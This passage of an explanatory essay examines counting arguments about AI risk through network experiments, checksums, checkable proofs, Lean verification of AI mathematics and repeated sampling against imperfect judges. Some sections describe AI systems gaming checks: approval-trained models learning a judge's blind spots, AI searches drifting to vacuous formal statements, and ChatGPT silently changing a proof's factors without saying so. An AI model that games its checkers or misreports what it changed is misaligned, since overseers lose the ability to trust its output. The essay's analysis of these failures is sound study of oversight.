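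Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, collected 2,000 networks this way, each fitting the same 16 images of handwritten zeros and sevens. The networks averaged 82.8% on new images. Functions drawn uniformly at random from all those that fit would average 50%, so drawing weights instead of functions accounts for most of the improvement over chance. Networks trained by gradient descent averaged 96.3%. An earlier study by Chiang and colleagues had found gradient descent and random drawing of weights about equally good. Peleg and Hein traced this to poorly scaled starting weights, which made gradient descent stall soon after it fitted the data and reach only 83.6%.

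Sixteen images is very few, and guess and check can't handle many more. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, 2026) instead used a method from statistical physics. A random walk through the weight settings keeps a running estimate of how common each combination of training and test accuracy is. It steers away from the common ones until it has covered every combination. The researchers restricted every weight to +1 or −1 and used ten-way classification, where random guessing scores 10%. The results for their basic network, which has 75,958 weights, were as follows.

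| Images | Training examples | Typical random weights that fit | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% |
| Handwritten digits | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% |
| Handwritten digits | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% |
| Clothing | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| Clothing | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| Clothing | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that gradient descent's advantage generally shrinks as the data grow. The accuracy gap does shrink in percentage points, but partly because both methods get closer to 100%. On the digits, random weights made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent when both had 30 examples, and 2.2 times as many when both had 600. On the clothing images, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4.

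These networks are tiny by current standards, so the exact split between volume and training method may not hold for large language models. Counting functions wrongly predicts that these networks will do no better than guessing on new images. Counting weight settings correctly predicts that they will generalize, but underestimates how well they do so when trained with gradient descent.

### Three answers to one question

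Some of the essay's critics replied that rejecting counts altogether goes too far. One commenter on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* pointed out that any probability needs a measure, a rule for how much weight each possibility gets. If the possibilities aren't equally likely, you can multiply their number by their relative probability. This commenter thought that under every reasonable measure, most of the ways an AI could generalize from its training would still be unwanted. Another participant asked what the counting then added. The fact that most lottery tickets lose is evidence about your own ticket only because every ticket has the same chance. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, almost every possible value for its bias is wrong, yet you can be confident that the true value is near 0.6.

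Counts can be used to predict whether a generator will be right only if the relative probabilities of its proposals are also known. With Kwa's counts, for example, a generator that was 2^100 times as likely to produce each correct proposal as each incorrect one would have even odds of being right.

Bertrand's paradox, which the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published in 1889, shows why "equal chances" can't supply the missing factor. Suppose an equilateral triangle has its corners on a circle, and a chord, a straight line joining two points of the circle, is drawn at random. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle?

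- Pick both ends at random on the circle, and turn the triangle so that one corner sits at the first end. The chord is longer if the second end lands on the third of the circle opposite that corner, so the probability is 1/3.
- Pick a random radius and a random point on it, and draw the chord through that point at right angles to the radius. The chord is longer if the point is on the inner half of the radius, so the probability is 1/2.
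- Pick a random point inside the circle and make it the chord's midpoint. The chord is longer if the point falls within a smaller circle of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

Each answer is right for its own procedure, and the question has no answer until someone specifies a procedure.

The share of acceptable AI outputs that are correct also depends on how they are counted. Suppose a judge would accept 100 different ideas as answers to a question, and only one of them is correct. If we count ideas, 1% of the acceptable answers are correct. If we count strings of text, about 91% are correct when the correct idea has a million wordings and each wrong idea has a thousand. If those two numbers are swapped, the share is about 0.001%. A particular model might express the correct idea in 60% of its accepted answers, and only this last figure is its precision.

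Kwa's 2^200 and 2^100 are counts of strings, so they depend on how many ways each idea can be worded. Hubinger's point about unused text doesn't settle whether correct or wrong ideas have more wordings. In a text of fixed length, a short idea has more versions because it leaves more room for padding, but this applies equally to wrong and correct ideas.

### Fitting data and winning approval

In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges finds the same mistake in creationist claims that a working protein is too improbable to arise by chance. Evolution keeps partial successes rather than assembling whole proteins at random, and working proteins resemble one another. The proteins for seeing red and green, for example, are about 96% similar. Gyges argues that AI development also builds in small steps on what already works. That is a good reason to reject the assumption of uniform draws, but small steps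 lead towards whatever the process selects for. If it selects for a judge's approval, they may lead to convincing falsehoods.

In the network experiments, fitting the training data was good evidence that a network was right, because the training labels were correct and the training examples came from the same source as the new ones. A network that erred on 10% of new cases therefore had about a 10% chance of failing on each training example. But if a judge always accepts a certain kind of error, checking a thousand more outputs will not remove that error, and f stops falling. Madhow and Wang extend their result to training data with some wrong labels, but if a fixed share of the labels is wrong, their limit on the error no longer shrinks to zero as the data grow.

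Good generalization can make the problem worse. A judge's consistent mistake is a pattern, and a network that learns it well will reproduce it on new questions. In the spiral experiment, ordinary training avoided the bad solutions when the loss didn't reward them, but Huang and colleagues found them easily once it did. Training for approval falls somewhere between those two cases, because it rewards a convincing falsehood as much as a correct answer that the judge likes equally well.

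People also help networks generalize. Belrose and Pope argue that deep learning must be strongly biased towards what humans want, or it would not be economically useful. A commenter on their essay objected that developers who see a network generalize badly collect more varied data and retrain it. Another commenter cited an experiment by Langosco and colleagues (2023), who trained a program to collect a coin that always lay at the right end of a video game level. The program learned to go right and ignore the coin. Moving the coin in a few percent of the training games fixed this, but somebody first had to notice that the program was missing the coin. If the judge makes the same mistake as the program, nobody relying on its verdicts will know there is anything to fix.

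## File checksums and computer-checked proofs

When a judge follows fixed rules, mathematicians can often work out how many wrong outputs it would accept. But that number can be a very poor guide to how hard it is to find one.

### Files with the same fingerprint

A checksum, or fingerprint, is a short string that a computer calculates from a file. People who download a program can check their copy by calculating its checksum and comparing it with the one the publisher lists. SHA-256, a widely used method, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit checksum. Here the comparison is the judge, the downloaded file is the output, and a convincing falsehood is a file that differs from the publisher's but has the same checksum.

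A megabyte is 8,000,000 bits, so there are 2^8,000,000 possible one-megabyte files but only 2^256 fingerprints. The average number of files per fingerprint is

2^8,000,000 / 2^256 = 2^7,999,744

One of these files is the original. The number of wrong ones has about 2.4 million digits, while Kwa's number of persuasive proposals, 2^200, has 61. By the counting argument, a file that passes the check would almost certainly be wrong. Yet people rely on such checks every day, and nobody has publicly produced two different files with the same SHA-256 fingerprint.

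The formula for precision explains why the checks work. Suppose 99% of downloads arrive intact and random errors damage the rest. A damaged file has about a 2^-256 chance of matching the original's fingerprint, so f is about 10^-77, and about one accepted file in 10^79 is wrong. An extremely large number of possible wrong files would pass, but about 2^256 would fail for each one that passes.

An attacker would use a cleverer method than damaging files at random, but trial and error would still be very unlikely to work. A machine that had tried 10^21 files per second since the Big Bang would have tried about 2^128 files, and its chance of having matched a given file's checksum would be one in 2^128. No publicly known shortcut brings the task close to feasible.

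Finding any two files with the same checksum is much easier, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of files. The same machine's 2^128 files would form about 2^255 pairs, so it would have a fair chance of finding a match if it could store all the files.

### What changed for MD5 and SHA-1

MD5 and SHA-1 are older file fingerprints, 128 and 160 bits long. Finding two different files with the same fingerprint by trial and error takes about 2^64 attempts for MD5 and 2^80 for SHA-1. In 2004 a team led by the cryptographer Xiaoyun Wang published matching pairs for MD5, and a year later Wang announced a faster search for SHA-1. The US standards agency NIST (2006) estimated that this search would take about 2^63 operations, roughly 130,000 times fewer than trial and error. Nobody had yet carried it out, but in 2017 researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI published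 two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint.

Researchers had found regularities in how the functions mix their input, so they could search among files that were far more likely than average to match. The number of matching pairs was the same before and after these discoveries, so counting them would not have revealed this danger in advance.

The same kind of search has succeeded only on weakened versions of SHA-256. The full function mixes its input in 64 steps, and the record for a practical attack is 31 steps, according to *Pushing the Limit of Memory-efficient Collision Attack Framework for SHA-2* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

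In all these attacks the attacker makes both files. Forging a file to match one that somebody else made is much harder, and nobody has publicly done it, even for MD5. Matching pairs are still dangerous, because someone can submit a harmless file for approval and later replace it with a harmful one that has the same checksum.

AI outputs differ in a similar way. An AI that must answer a particular question can fool the judge only with a convincing falsehood about that question, while one that can choose its topic can use whichever convincing falsehood is easiest to find. The AI alignment researcher in Leike's plan has much of this freedom, since any promising idea would be acceptable.

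Nobody has proved that it is hard to find two different files with the same SHA-256 checksum. People trust the function because many skilled researchers have tried and failed to break it. Those researchers now have AI to help them. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that an AI model found better attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the AES cipher that Dai discussed in 2022. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (2026), the cryptographer Aumasson explains that the attack on one version of HAWK lowers its estimated security from 128 bits to at most 108, which reduces an attacker's work by a factor of about a million. The AES attack covers seven of the ten rounds and doesn't threaten the full cipher. Aumasson thought the model's failure to find anything stronger was perhaps more significant.

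In the 1980s, Gilles Brassard, David Chaum and Claude Crépeau studied proofs with the same kind of weakness, which Silvio Micali later called *computationally sound*. Proofs of false claims that the checker would accept exist, and may be very numerous. A prover with unlimited computing power could find one, but finding one would take more computation than is realistic. This guarantee weakens as searchers improve, even if the judge stays the same.

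### Reading a few symbols of a proof

If one line of a 10,000-line proof is wrong, a judge who reads ten lines at random will miss the error 99.9% of the time. It therefore seems that a judge who reads only a small part of each proof must accept many false ones.

In the early 1990s, computer scientists proved that this doesn't follow. Anyone who has an ordinary formal proof can rewrite it as a *probabilistically checkable proof*. The new version is longer, but the judge needs to read only a fixed number of randomly chosen symbols, however long the proof is. A correctly rewritten proof always passes. If the claim is false (strictly, if it has no proof within an agreed length), no text passes more than half the time. Repeating the check k times with fresh random choices lowers that limit to 2^-k.

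The method works by spreading every error over the whole text. For example, a simple code turns a string of n bits into a table that records, for every subset of positions, whether the bits there add up to an odd or an even number. If two strings differ anywhere, their tables differ in exactly half of the entries. This is because, for any position where the strings differ, the subsets can be grouped into pairs that differ only in whether they include that position, and the tables disagree on exactly one subset in each pair.

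A judge who compares one random entry therefore notices the difference half the time, and one who compares 20 misses it about once in a million attempts. The table is impractically long because n bits need 2^n entries. Efficient constructions use more compact codes and also test whether the text is a valid table.

An enormous number of texts can still pass any single reading. If the text has a million bits and the judge looks at 300 of them, any pattern in those 300 places that satisfies the judge occurs in 2^999,700 different texts, and all of them pass. But the generator has to write the text before the judge chooses where to look, and a different set of texts passes the next reading. For false claims, f is at most 2^-k, even if the generator has unlimited computing power and optimizes against the judge.

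With f this low, almost all accepted proofs are correct even if the generator is poor. If only one submission in a million is a correct proof and the judge repeats the check 40 times, more than 99.9999% of the accepted proofs are correct. This judge will occasionally accept a wrong proof, so premise 1 of the counting argument is true, but premise 3 fails because looking correct is so closely tied to being correct.

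Joe Kilian combined this method with fingerprints in 1992. The prover first commits to a fingerprint of the rewritten proof, then reveals only the symbols that the judge asks for. The fingerprint prevents the prover from changing the text after learning where the judge will look. Many texts share each fingerprint, so the protection now depends on nobody being able to find two suitable texts with the same one.

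Micali then removed the conversation by calculating the judge's choices from the fingerprint. This lets a cheat test many versions of the text in private. Each small change produces a new set of positions for the judge to check, and after about 2^k changes one version will probably pass. A k of 40 would be too low here, since ordinary computers can make a trillion attempts, but a k of 128 would be enough.

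All of this requires a claim precise enough to have a formal proof. Nobody knows how to rewrite a research proposal so that its flaws show up wherever a reviewer looks, although AI debate before a human judge uses ideas from the same branch of mathematics.

### How a proof checker works

Lean is a programming language in which people and AIs can write definitions, theorems and proofs for a computer to check. A small program called the kernel checks that every step of a proof follows by fixed rules from the definitions, the axioms and earlier results. Authors often use other software, including AI, to find the steps. Mistakes by that software don't make the result unreliable, because the kernel checks its output. An author can leave a gap by writing "sorry", but Lean then flags the proof as incomplete. An accepted proof covers every case of a theorem, while tests try a program on only some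 of its possible inputs.

In terms of the 50-step model, Lean is meant to be a judge with k = 0, which accepts only correct proofs, however long they are. Bugs in the kernel could still let an incorrect proof through, so people sometimes check the same proof with a second, independently written kernel.

OpenAI used Lean for several of its best-known results of 2026. In November it proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4, so multiplying two large tables with n rows and n columns takes about n^2.25 operations. Many researchers had expected a number close to n^2. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes a 111-page paper with a short, readable formal statement. Several mathematicians had already re-proved the upper half of the result, that n^2.25 operations are enough, and Shpilka worked out an explicit algorithm in *Exposition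 of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (2026).

The lower bound, that no method does better, is newer. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes how a little-known outside group rebuilt 592 modules of the Lean code. Two separately written checkers accepted all 95,910 declarations in those modules.

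OpenAI also disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns shapes with flat faces in any number of dimensions. The conjecture held that any two corners of such a shape are connected by a path along its edges, with a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of faces and dimensions. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, the mathematician Kalai (2026) counts this among many AI results on questions that Kalai had posed or studied.

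In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts writes of believing the result because it has a Lean certificate, without having looked at the proof. The smallest shape in OpenAI's construction apparently has about 10^(10^19) dimensions, so nobody could check the counterexample by examining it. An expert can reasonably accept such a proof unread because the checker's reliability doesn't depend on how long or strange the proof is.

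### What the formal statement says

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it can't check that the statement means what its author intended. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examines ten results that OpenAI announced in August 2026, all with Lean proofs. It distinguishes between the theorem Lean checked, the theorem in the published paper, and the advertised achievement.

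Comparing formal statements with their originals is far less work than checking proofs. For the same ten results, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that a reader has to compare twelve statements instead of checking 249 pages. This resembles the version of the 50-step model in which all the judge's blind spots are at one step, except that here reviewers know which step it is.

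Even so, the formal and published versions often differ. The theorem in the matrix multiplication paper allows division, but the Lean statement doesn't. Maier considers the difference small, because Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that allowing division doesn't change the exponent over infinite fields. The gap is wider for the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that a space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere must have the standard sphere's smooth structure. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), OpenAI's papers present infinitely many counterexamples, but the proof Lean accepted covers only one, which is enough to disprove the conjecture.

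A formal statement can also be empty. If a mistake in a definition means that nothing can satisfy it, every theorem about all the objects it defines is trivially true. *The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026) describes a deliberate search for such mistakes. An AI agent spent several hours trying to prove something that should have been out of reach, or to contradict one of the published results the project relied on. The paper reports two problems. One formal statement didn't match its source, and another matched a source that was itself wrong.

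Such mistakes aren't rare in collections of formal mathematics. In *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想！*, the technology writer 梦晨 (2026) mentions an audit of five widely used Lean benchmarks that produced 4,833 findings. These included false statements, empty theorems and unsound axioms, all of which had passed the machine check.

The risk is greatest when the same AI writes both the statement and the proof. An AI that keeps trying until Lean accepts something will favour statements that are easy to prove, and empty ones are the easiest. People can prevent this by choosing the statement in advance. A tool called Comparator then checks that the proof establishes exactly that statement and uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

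A dispute over another August result shows how hard these questions can be to settle. Connes's rigidity conjecture says that if two groups (algebraic structures that describe symmetry) satisfy certain conditions and produce the same algebra, they must be the same group. OpenAI disproved it with 37,000 lines of Lean. The next day J. L. Nielsen replied that one of OpenAI's groups didn't meet the conditions, and backed the objection with Lean proofs. A post by theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes Nielsen as saying the conjecture "remains open".

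Lean accepted the proofs on both sides. Unless Lean itself is inconsistent, they can't be about the same groups under the same definitions, so at least one side's formal statements don't mean what their author thinks. The evidence so far favours OpenAI. Zhou (2026), in *ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity*, separately disproved the conjecture with a different pair of groups. This doesn't settle whether OpenAI's own groups also disprove it, but according to the one specialist assessment that Sienicki and Sienicki found, the main construction is sound.

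### The written proof

Readers who want to understand a result usually turn to the written proof, which Lean doesn't check. When OpenAI proved in September that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up in finite time, it also released a Lean proof. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, thought the Lean proof deserved more attention. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared it with the written proof. They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, but found that its argument often differs from the paper's. For example, the paper controls the first m derivatives of one function using m + 4 derivatives of another, while the closest Lean result needs m + 5. They say the Lean proof therefore gives no assurance that the written argument is right, though they don't say it is wrong.

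In a smaller test, Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for a Lean version. The faulty proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², when the correct factors are (x − 1)²(x + 1). ChatGPT used the correct factors without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result. The theorem is true, but anyone who took Lean's acceptance as confirmation of the original proof would have been wrong.

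Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than deciding whether any given program halts. This result concerns the hardest cases, so Christiano's answer to Wentworth's halting example applies here too. If a statement is ambiguous, the reader can ask for a clearer one.

### Grading proofs written in words

Most AI proofs have no formal version, so a person or another AI has to judge them. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a large collection of AI-written proofs, reports that human judges marked each proof as correct or incorrect and flagged fewer than 3% as uncertain. That figure measures the judges' confidence, not their accuracy. For *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026), two experts independently graded the same 65 answers, and their grades differed by 1.08 points on average, so at least one of them must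 often have been slightly off.

AI graders can look very accurate when researchers compare averages. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) covers 840 solutions that 14 AI models wrote for competition problems. An AI grader's average grade for each model correlated with the experts' average at 0.96 on the easier problems and 0.93 on the harder ones. However, errors on individual proofs can cancel out in an average, and a grader that gave every solution two points too many would still have a perfect correlation. The paper recommends using the AI grader alongside human checking.

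Grades for individual proofs are less reliable. The AI grader in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) overrated 10.8% of solutions by more than one point and underrated 12.2% by more than one point. A perfect solution can't be overrated, so the share of overrated solutions among the flawed ones must be higher. If 60% of the solutions were flawed, it would be 18%. Some overrated solutions had all the sections and lemmas that the marking scheme called for, but their central claim was false.

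The same grader made large errors on 28.9% of the solutions by o3, the model it was built on, compared with 23.3% and 16.9% for two other sets. A judge that resembles the generator may miss the same errors, in which case f is higher than tests on other generators would suggest. *RefGrader* (2025) reports substantially better grading when an AI can compare a proof with several reference solutions in a multi-step process, but open problems have no reference solutions.

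Human reviewers also reject correct work. Sienicki and Sienicki describe an audit whose objection to one of OpenAI's August proofs was later withdrawn. Software that extracted the text from a PDF had dropped a bar over a symbol, which turned the probability of failure into the probability of success. Across 18 assessments of the ten results, they found that no reported error in a main result held up under further checking. The assessments differed in depth, though, and one reviewer found part of a proof too compressed to verify.

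OpenAI's results without Lean proofs have a worse record. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) repeats the company's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". Maier reports that OpenAI withdrew three unformalized papers in October after a sign error was found.

The difference in f, the share of wrong proofs accepted, matters most when correct proofs are rare. Suppose an AI solves 10% of the hard problems it attempts, and a grader accepts 90% of its correct proofs (τ) and 15% of its wrong ones (f). Only 40% of the accepted proofs are then correct. If the AI had to submit Lean proofs instead, and 1% of its wrong outputs were accepted because of a faulty formal statement, about 91% of the accepted proofs would be correct at the same τ.

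## Drawing many samples and keeping one that passes

The simplest way to optimize for acceptance is to draw N outputs from a generator, show each one to the same judge, and submit one that passes. Programmers do this when they have a model generate programs until one passes the tests. Neither the generator nor the judge changes, so any shift towards convincing falsehoods comes from the selection alone.

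### The formula and its ceiling

Iyengar worked out how often this procedure submits a correct output. The answer combines the numerator of the precision formula, a = τp, with its denominator, the chance that the judge accepts a single draw:

s = a + f(1 − p)

The judge rejects all N draws with probability (1 − s)^N, so at least one passes with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N. Whatever passes is correct with probability a/s, which is the precision, and the fate of the other draws makes no difference to that. If the procedure submits the first accepted output, or a random one of them, and fails when nothing passes, its chance of success is

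S_N = (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N)

As N grows, the second factor approaches 1 and S_N approaches a/s. Drawing more samples raises the chance that at least one passes, without making a passing output more reliable. Suppose the judge accepts 95% of correct outputs and 2% of wrong ones (τ = 0.95 and f = 0.02).

| Correct share (p) | 1 draw | 10 draws | 100 draws | Ceiling (a/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 48% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
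| 0.05 | 5% | 36% | 71% | 71% |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.9% | 4.0% | 4.5% |

In the bottom row, more than 95% of the outputs that pass are wrong, which is nearly as bleak as the counting argument's conclusion. Only one draw in 1,000 is correct, while the judge accepts about one in 50 wrong outputs. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) shows that the search takes 1/s draws on average, where s is the chance that the judge accepts a draw. That is about 48 draws in this case, so the search usually stops long before it reaches a correct output.

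The same judge gives 98% precision in the top row, however many convincing falsehoods exist. Precision depends on how p compares with f. Nearly everything that passes is right when p is far above f, but when p is far below f, nearly all of it is wrong, as the counting argument predicts.

Among accepted outputs, the odds of being correct are τ/f times the odds before judging, no matter how many samples are drawn. With these rates, that is a factor of 47.5, or about 5.6 bits of selection toward truth. Kwa thought an AI would need 100 such bits and was right that further selection for appearance could not provide them. The remaining bits have to come from a better generator or a better judge.

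Iyengar proved that false acceptances lower the success rate by at most N × f, so a developer who tries the method with only a few draws per problem could easily miss the ceiling. At p = 0.05, five draws succeed 20.8% of the time, compared with 21.6% if f were 0. With 100 draws, the rates are 71% and 99%.

A judge can also be too strict. With a single draw, S_N is just τp, so the judge can only reduce the number of problems solved. Iyengar found that an AI judge of AI-written fixes to real software faults lowered the share of faults fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because it rejected good fixes and there was no second attempt. Leike had suggested that computing power could make up for a judge who rejects most good proposals. Under the formula, it can, provided that f is extremely low. Suppose one proposal in 100 is correct and the judge accepts one correct proposal in 1,000. Then a million proposals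 include ten that are correct and accepted. If the judge also accepts one wrong proposal in a million, about 91% of the accepted proposals are correct. If it accepts one wrong proposal in 100,000, only about half are.

Iyengar tested the formula by fitting it to 32 samples per problem and predicting the success rate for up to 8,192. With a simulated judge, the predictions were off by 1.9 percentage points on average, compared with 7.6 for a curve that extrapolated the early growth. With real tests on programming-contest problems, the formula's error was 2.1 points and the curve's was 2.8. The formula assumes that samples for the same problem are independent, so it may do worse when a model keeps producing near-copies of the same answer.

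### Finding the correct sample

*Coverage* is the share of problems for which at least one sampled answer is correct. A perfect judge would pick a correct answer to every one of those problems. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how far ordinary methods of choosing an answer fall short of that. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, answer each of 128 problems from the MATH collection 10,000 times. Coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 answers per problem to 98.44% with all 10,000.

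They then tried three ways of choosing an answer without knowing which were correct: taking the most common answer, taking the one that a reward model scored highest, and taking a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. When the number of answers rose from 100 to 10,000, the largest improvement for any method was from 40.50% to 41.41%. When Iyengar reanalysed the same samples, majority voting stayed near 43%. The vote therefore chose a wrong answer for more than half of the problems, even though a correct one was usually among the samples for those problems.

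A majority vote compares the answers with one another instead of relying on a fixed judge, but it has a ceiling too. According to *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026), coverage depends on what the model could ever produce, while voting depends on whether its most common answer is right. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time. A vote over thousands of draws will almost always be wrong, which makes it less accurate than a single draw. Brown and colleagues found many problems that the model could solve only occasionally, some in 1% of attempts or fewer, and a vote can't find such rare correct answers.

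When a proof checker such as Lean checks the samples, higher coverage means higher success. Results that rely on software tests need more caution. By giving a model 250 attempts per problem instead of one, Brown and colleagues raised the share of software faults it fixed from 15.9% to 56%. They used the same tests to choose the fixes and to score them, so a wrong fix that passed would count as a success. For 11.3% of the problems, the tests gave inconsistent results on the same fix.

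Applying the formula to an average success rate can also mislead. The model's average success rate on the MATH problems was 27%. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would give 96% coverage, but Iyengar reports that actual coverage was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Coverage therefore has to be calculated from each problem's own p and then averaged.

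### Programs that pass the tests

To measure how many wrong programs get through, a researcher needs a more reliable check than the one used for selection. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied HumanEval and MBPP, a similar collection. Like Iyengar later, they used the original tests to select programs and a larger set of tests to determine which were correct. Each model generated at least 200 programs per task for HumanEval and 50 for MBPP.

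One HumanEval task is to write a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A model wrote a program that did this but also cut off everything after the decimal point. The program passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing programs that were wrong. Many models could not have matched the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o, the strongest model tested, however many samples they drew.

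Iyengar found that the HumanEval tests accepted 31% of GPT-4o's wrong programs and only 1.5% of those from the much weaker Vicuna-7B. This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' result because the two concern different fractions. Stroebl and colleagues measured the fraction of accepted programs that were wrong, and Iyengar measured f, the fraction of wrong programs that the tests accepted. Suppose the weak model is right 5% of the time and the strong one 85%, and the tests accept every correct program. With Iyengar's values of f, about 78% of the weak model's passing programs are correct, compared with about 95% of the strong model's. The tests accept a much larger share of the strong model's wrong programs, but it writes so few of them that its passing programs are still more reliable. In this example, even without testing, the strong model's programs are correct more often (85%) than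 the weak model's passing programs.

If the judge gives scores, developers can partly correct for a rising f by adjusting the cutoff for passing. They can't do this with a test suite that returns only pass or fail. Iyengar compared wrong answers from a large and a small Llama model, using 19 reward models that accepted any answer above a fixed score. Sixteen of the 19 accepted more of the large model's wrong answers than the small model's. When Iyengar reset the cutoffs so that 90% of each Llama model's correct answers passed, only nine did, about what chance would give.

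### Why late successes are less reliable

For a single problem, the tenth draw is as likely to be correct as the first. But across many problems, outputs that pass on later draws are wrong more often, because the generator solves the easy problems early and the hard ones remain.

Stroebl and colleagues built a simple model of this from figures they measured for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. They called a task easy if Llama solved it at least half the time. Easy tasks made up 58% of the total, and Llama solved them 87% of the time. The other 42% were hard, and it solved them 13% of the time. On both kinds, the tests accepted every correct program and 25% of the wrong ones. If Llama attempts 1,000 tasks and stops on each one when a program passes, these figures imply the following.

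| Attempt | Hard tasks among those left | New correct programs | New wrong programs that pass | Wrong share of new passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 559 | 110 | 16% |
| 2 | 83% | 85 | 61 | 42% |
| 3 | 97% | 28 | 39 | 58% |
| 4 | over 99% | 16 | 25 | 62% |

The judge is equally strict throughout, with f at 25% in every row. By the third attempt nearly all the remaining tasks are hard, and on hard tasks the model writes more wrong programs that pass than correct ones.

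Whether another attempt is worth making then depends on how much harm a wrong program does. If it does as much harm as a correct one does good, it is best to stop after two attempts, since the third adds 39 wrong programs and only 28 correct ones. If it does ten times as much harm, even the first attempt isn't worthwhile. In their experiments, Stroebl and colleagues found that when a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they tested. With more attempts, the share of wrong programs rose steeply for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama models, and they could not explain the difference.

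In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) checked for the same effect in mathematics by re-examining accepted answers. Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, answered each problem up to eight times, and a program accepted an answer if its final result matched the reference. The researchers grouped the problems by how many attempts the model needed before an answer passed, leaving out those where it never failed within the attempts they counted. They drew 100 accepted answers at random from each group, and three people with mathematics PhDs graded them without knowing which group each came from. Two AI judges graded a sample of 1,000 accepted answers per group.

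| Grader | Wrong, within 2 attempts | Wrong, 3–4 attempts | Wrong, 5–8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians | 28% | 35% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 11.8% | 18.4% | 24.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 6.7% | 9.5% | 12.6% |

With 100 answers per group, the step from 28% to 35% could easily be chance, but the rise from 28% to 49% is unlikely to be. All of these answers had the expected final result, so "wrong" here must mostly mean that the reasoning was unsound. Unsound reasoning matters less to someone who only wants the number, but it matters a great deal if developers use the answers to train the next model. Only one person graded each answer, so the figures don't show how often the mathematicians would have disagreed. The error rates from the AI judges followed the same trend but were much lower. In each group, the DeepSeek model's figure was roughly half the mathematicians',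 and the Qwen model's was about a quarter.

Brown and colleagues got a much better result on easier material. They read 105 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's solutions to grade-school problems, all of which had reached the expected answer, and judged the reasoning sound in 96. Three of the other nine were for a problem whose reference answer was wrong. The larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct attempted that problem 10,000 times and never gave the incorrect reference answer. It passed every other problem in the sample at least once.

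Rao and colleagues also explain why the number of attempts is informative. Suppose one answer in 50 passes, and the judge accepts 2% of wrong answers. A generator that could never solve the problem would pass just as often, so a pass is no evidence that this one can. If one answer in two had passed, wrong answers alone could hardly explain the rate, and the best estimate is that about 98% of the passes are correct. Rao and colleagues proved that if every level of ability is equally likely beforehand, the expected share of passes that are wrong keeps rising with the number of attempts needed to get a single pass. Anyone who uses this method should therefore record how many outputs the judge rejected before it accepted one, since this takes no extra effort and gives evidence about reliability that the accepted output alone does not.

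Different models tend to fail on the same hard problems, which limits how much adding a second model helps. On the MATH problems, Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between the success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-7B. The same 38 of the 128 problems were solved less than 5% of the time by each model. Splitting the attempts between the two added 1.6 percentage points of coverage, compared with the roughly five points expected if their failures were independent.

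### Asking the judge again

The reply about scrutiny suggests another remedy, having the judge check each output several times and taking the majority verdict. This works very well if the judge's errors are random. Suppose that on each check the judge has a 2% chance of accepting any wrong output and a 95% chance of accepting any correct one. At p = 0.001, a majority of three verdicts raises the ceiling from 4.5% to 46%, and a majority of five raises it to 93%.

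But if the judge has fixed blind spots, the same 2% of wrong outputs fool it every time. Asking it again about an output then gives the same verdict, so the ceiling stays at 4.5%.

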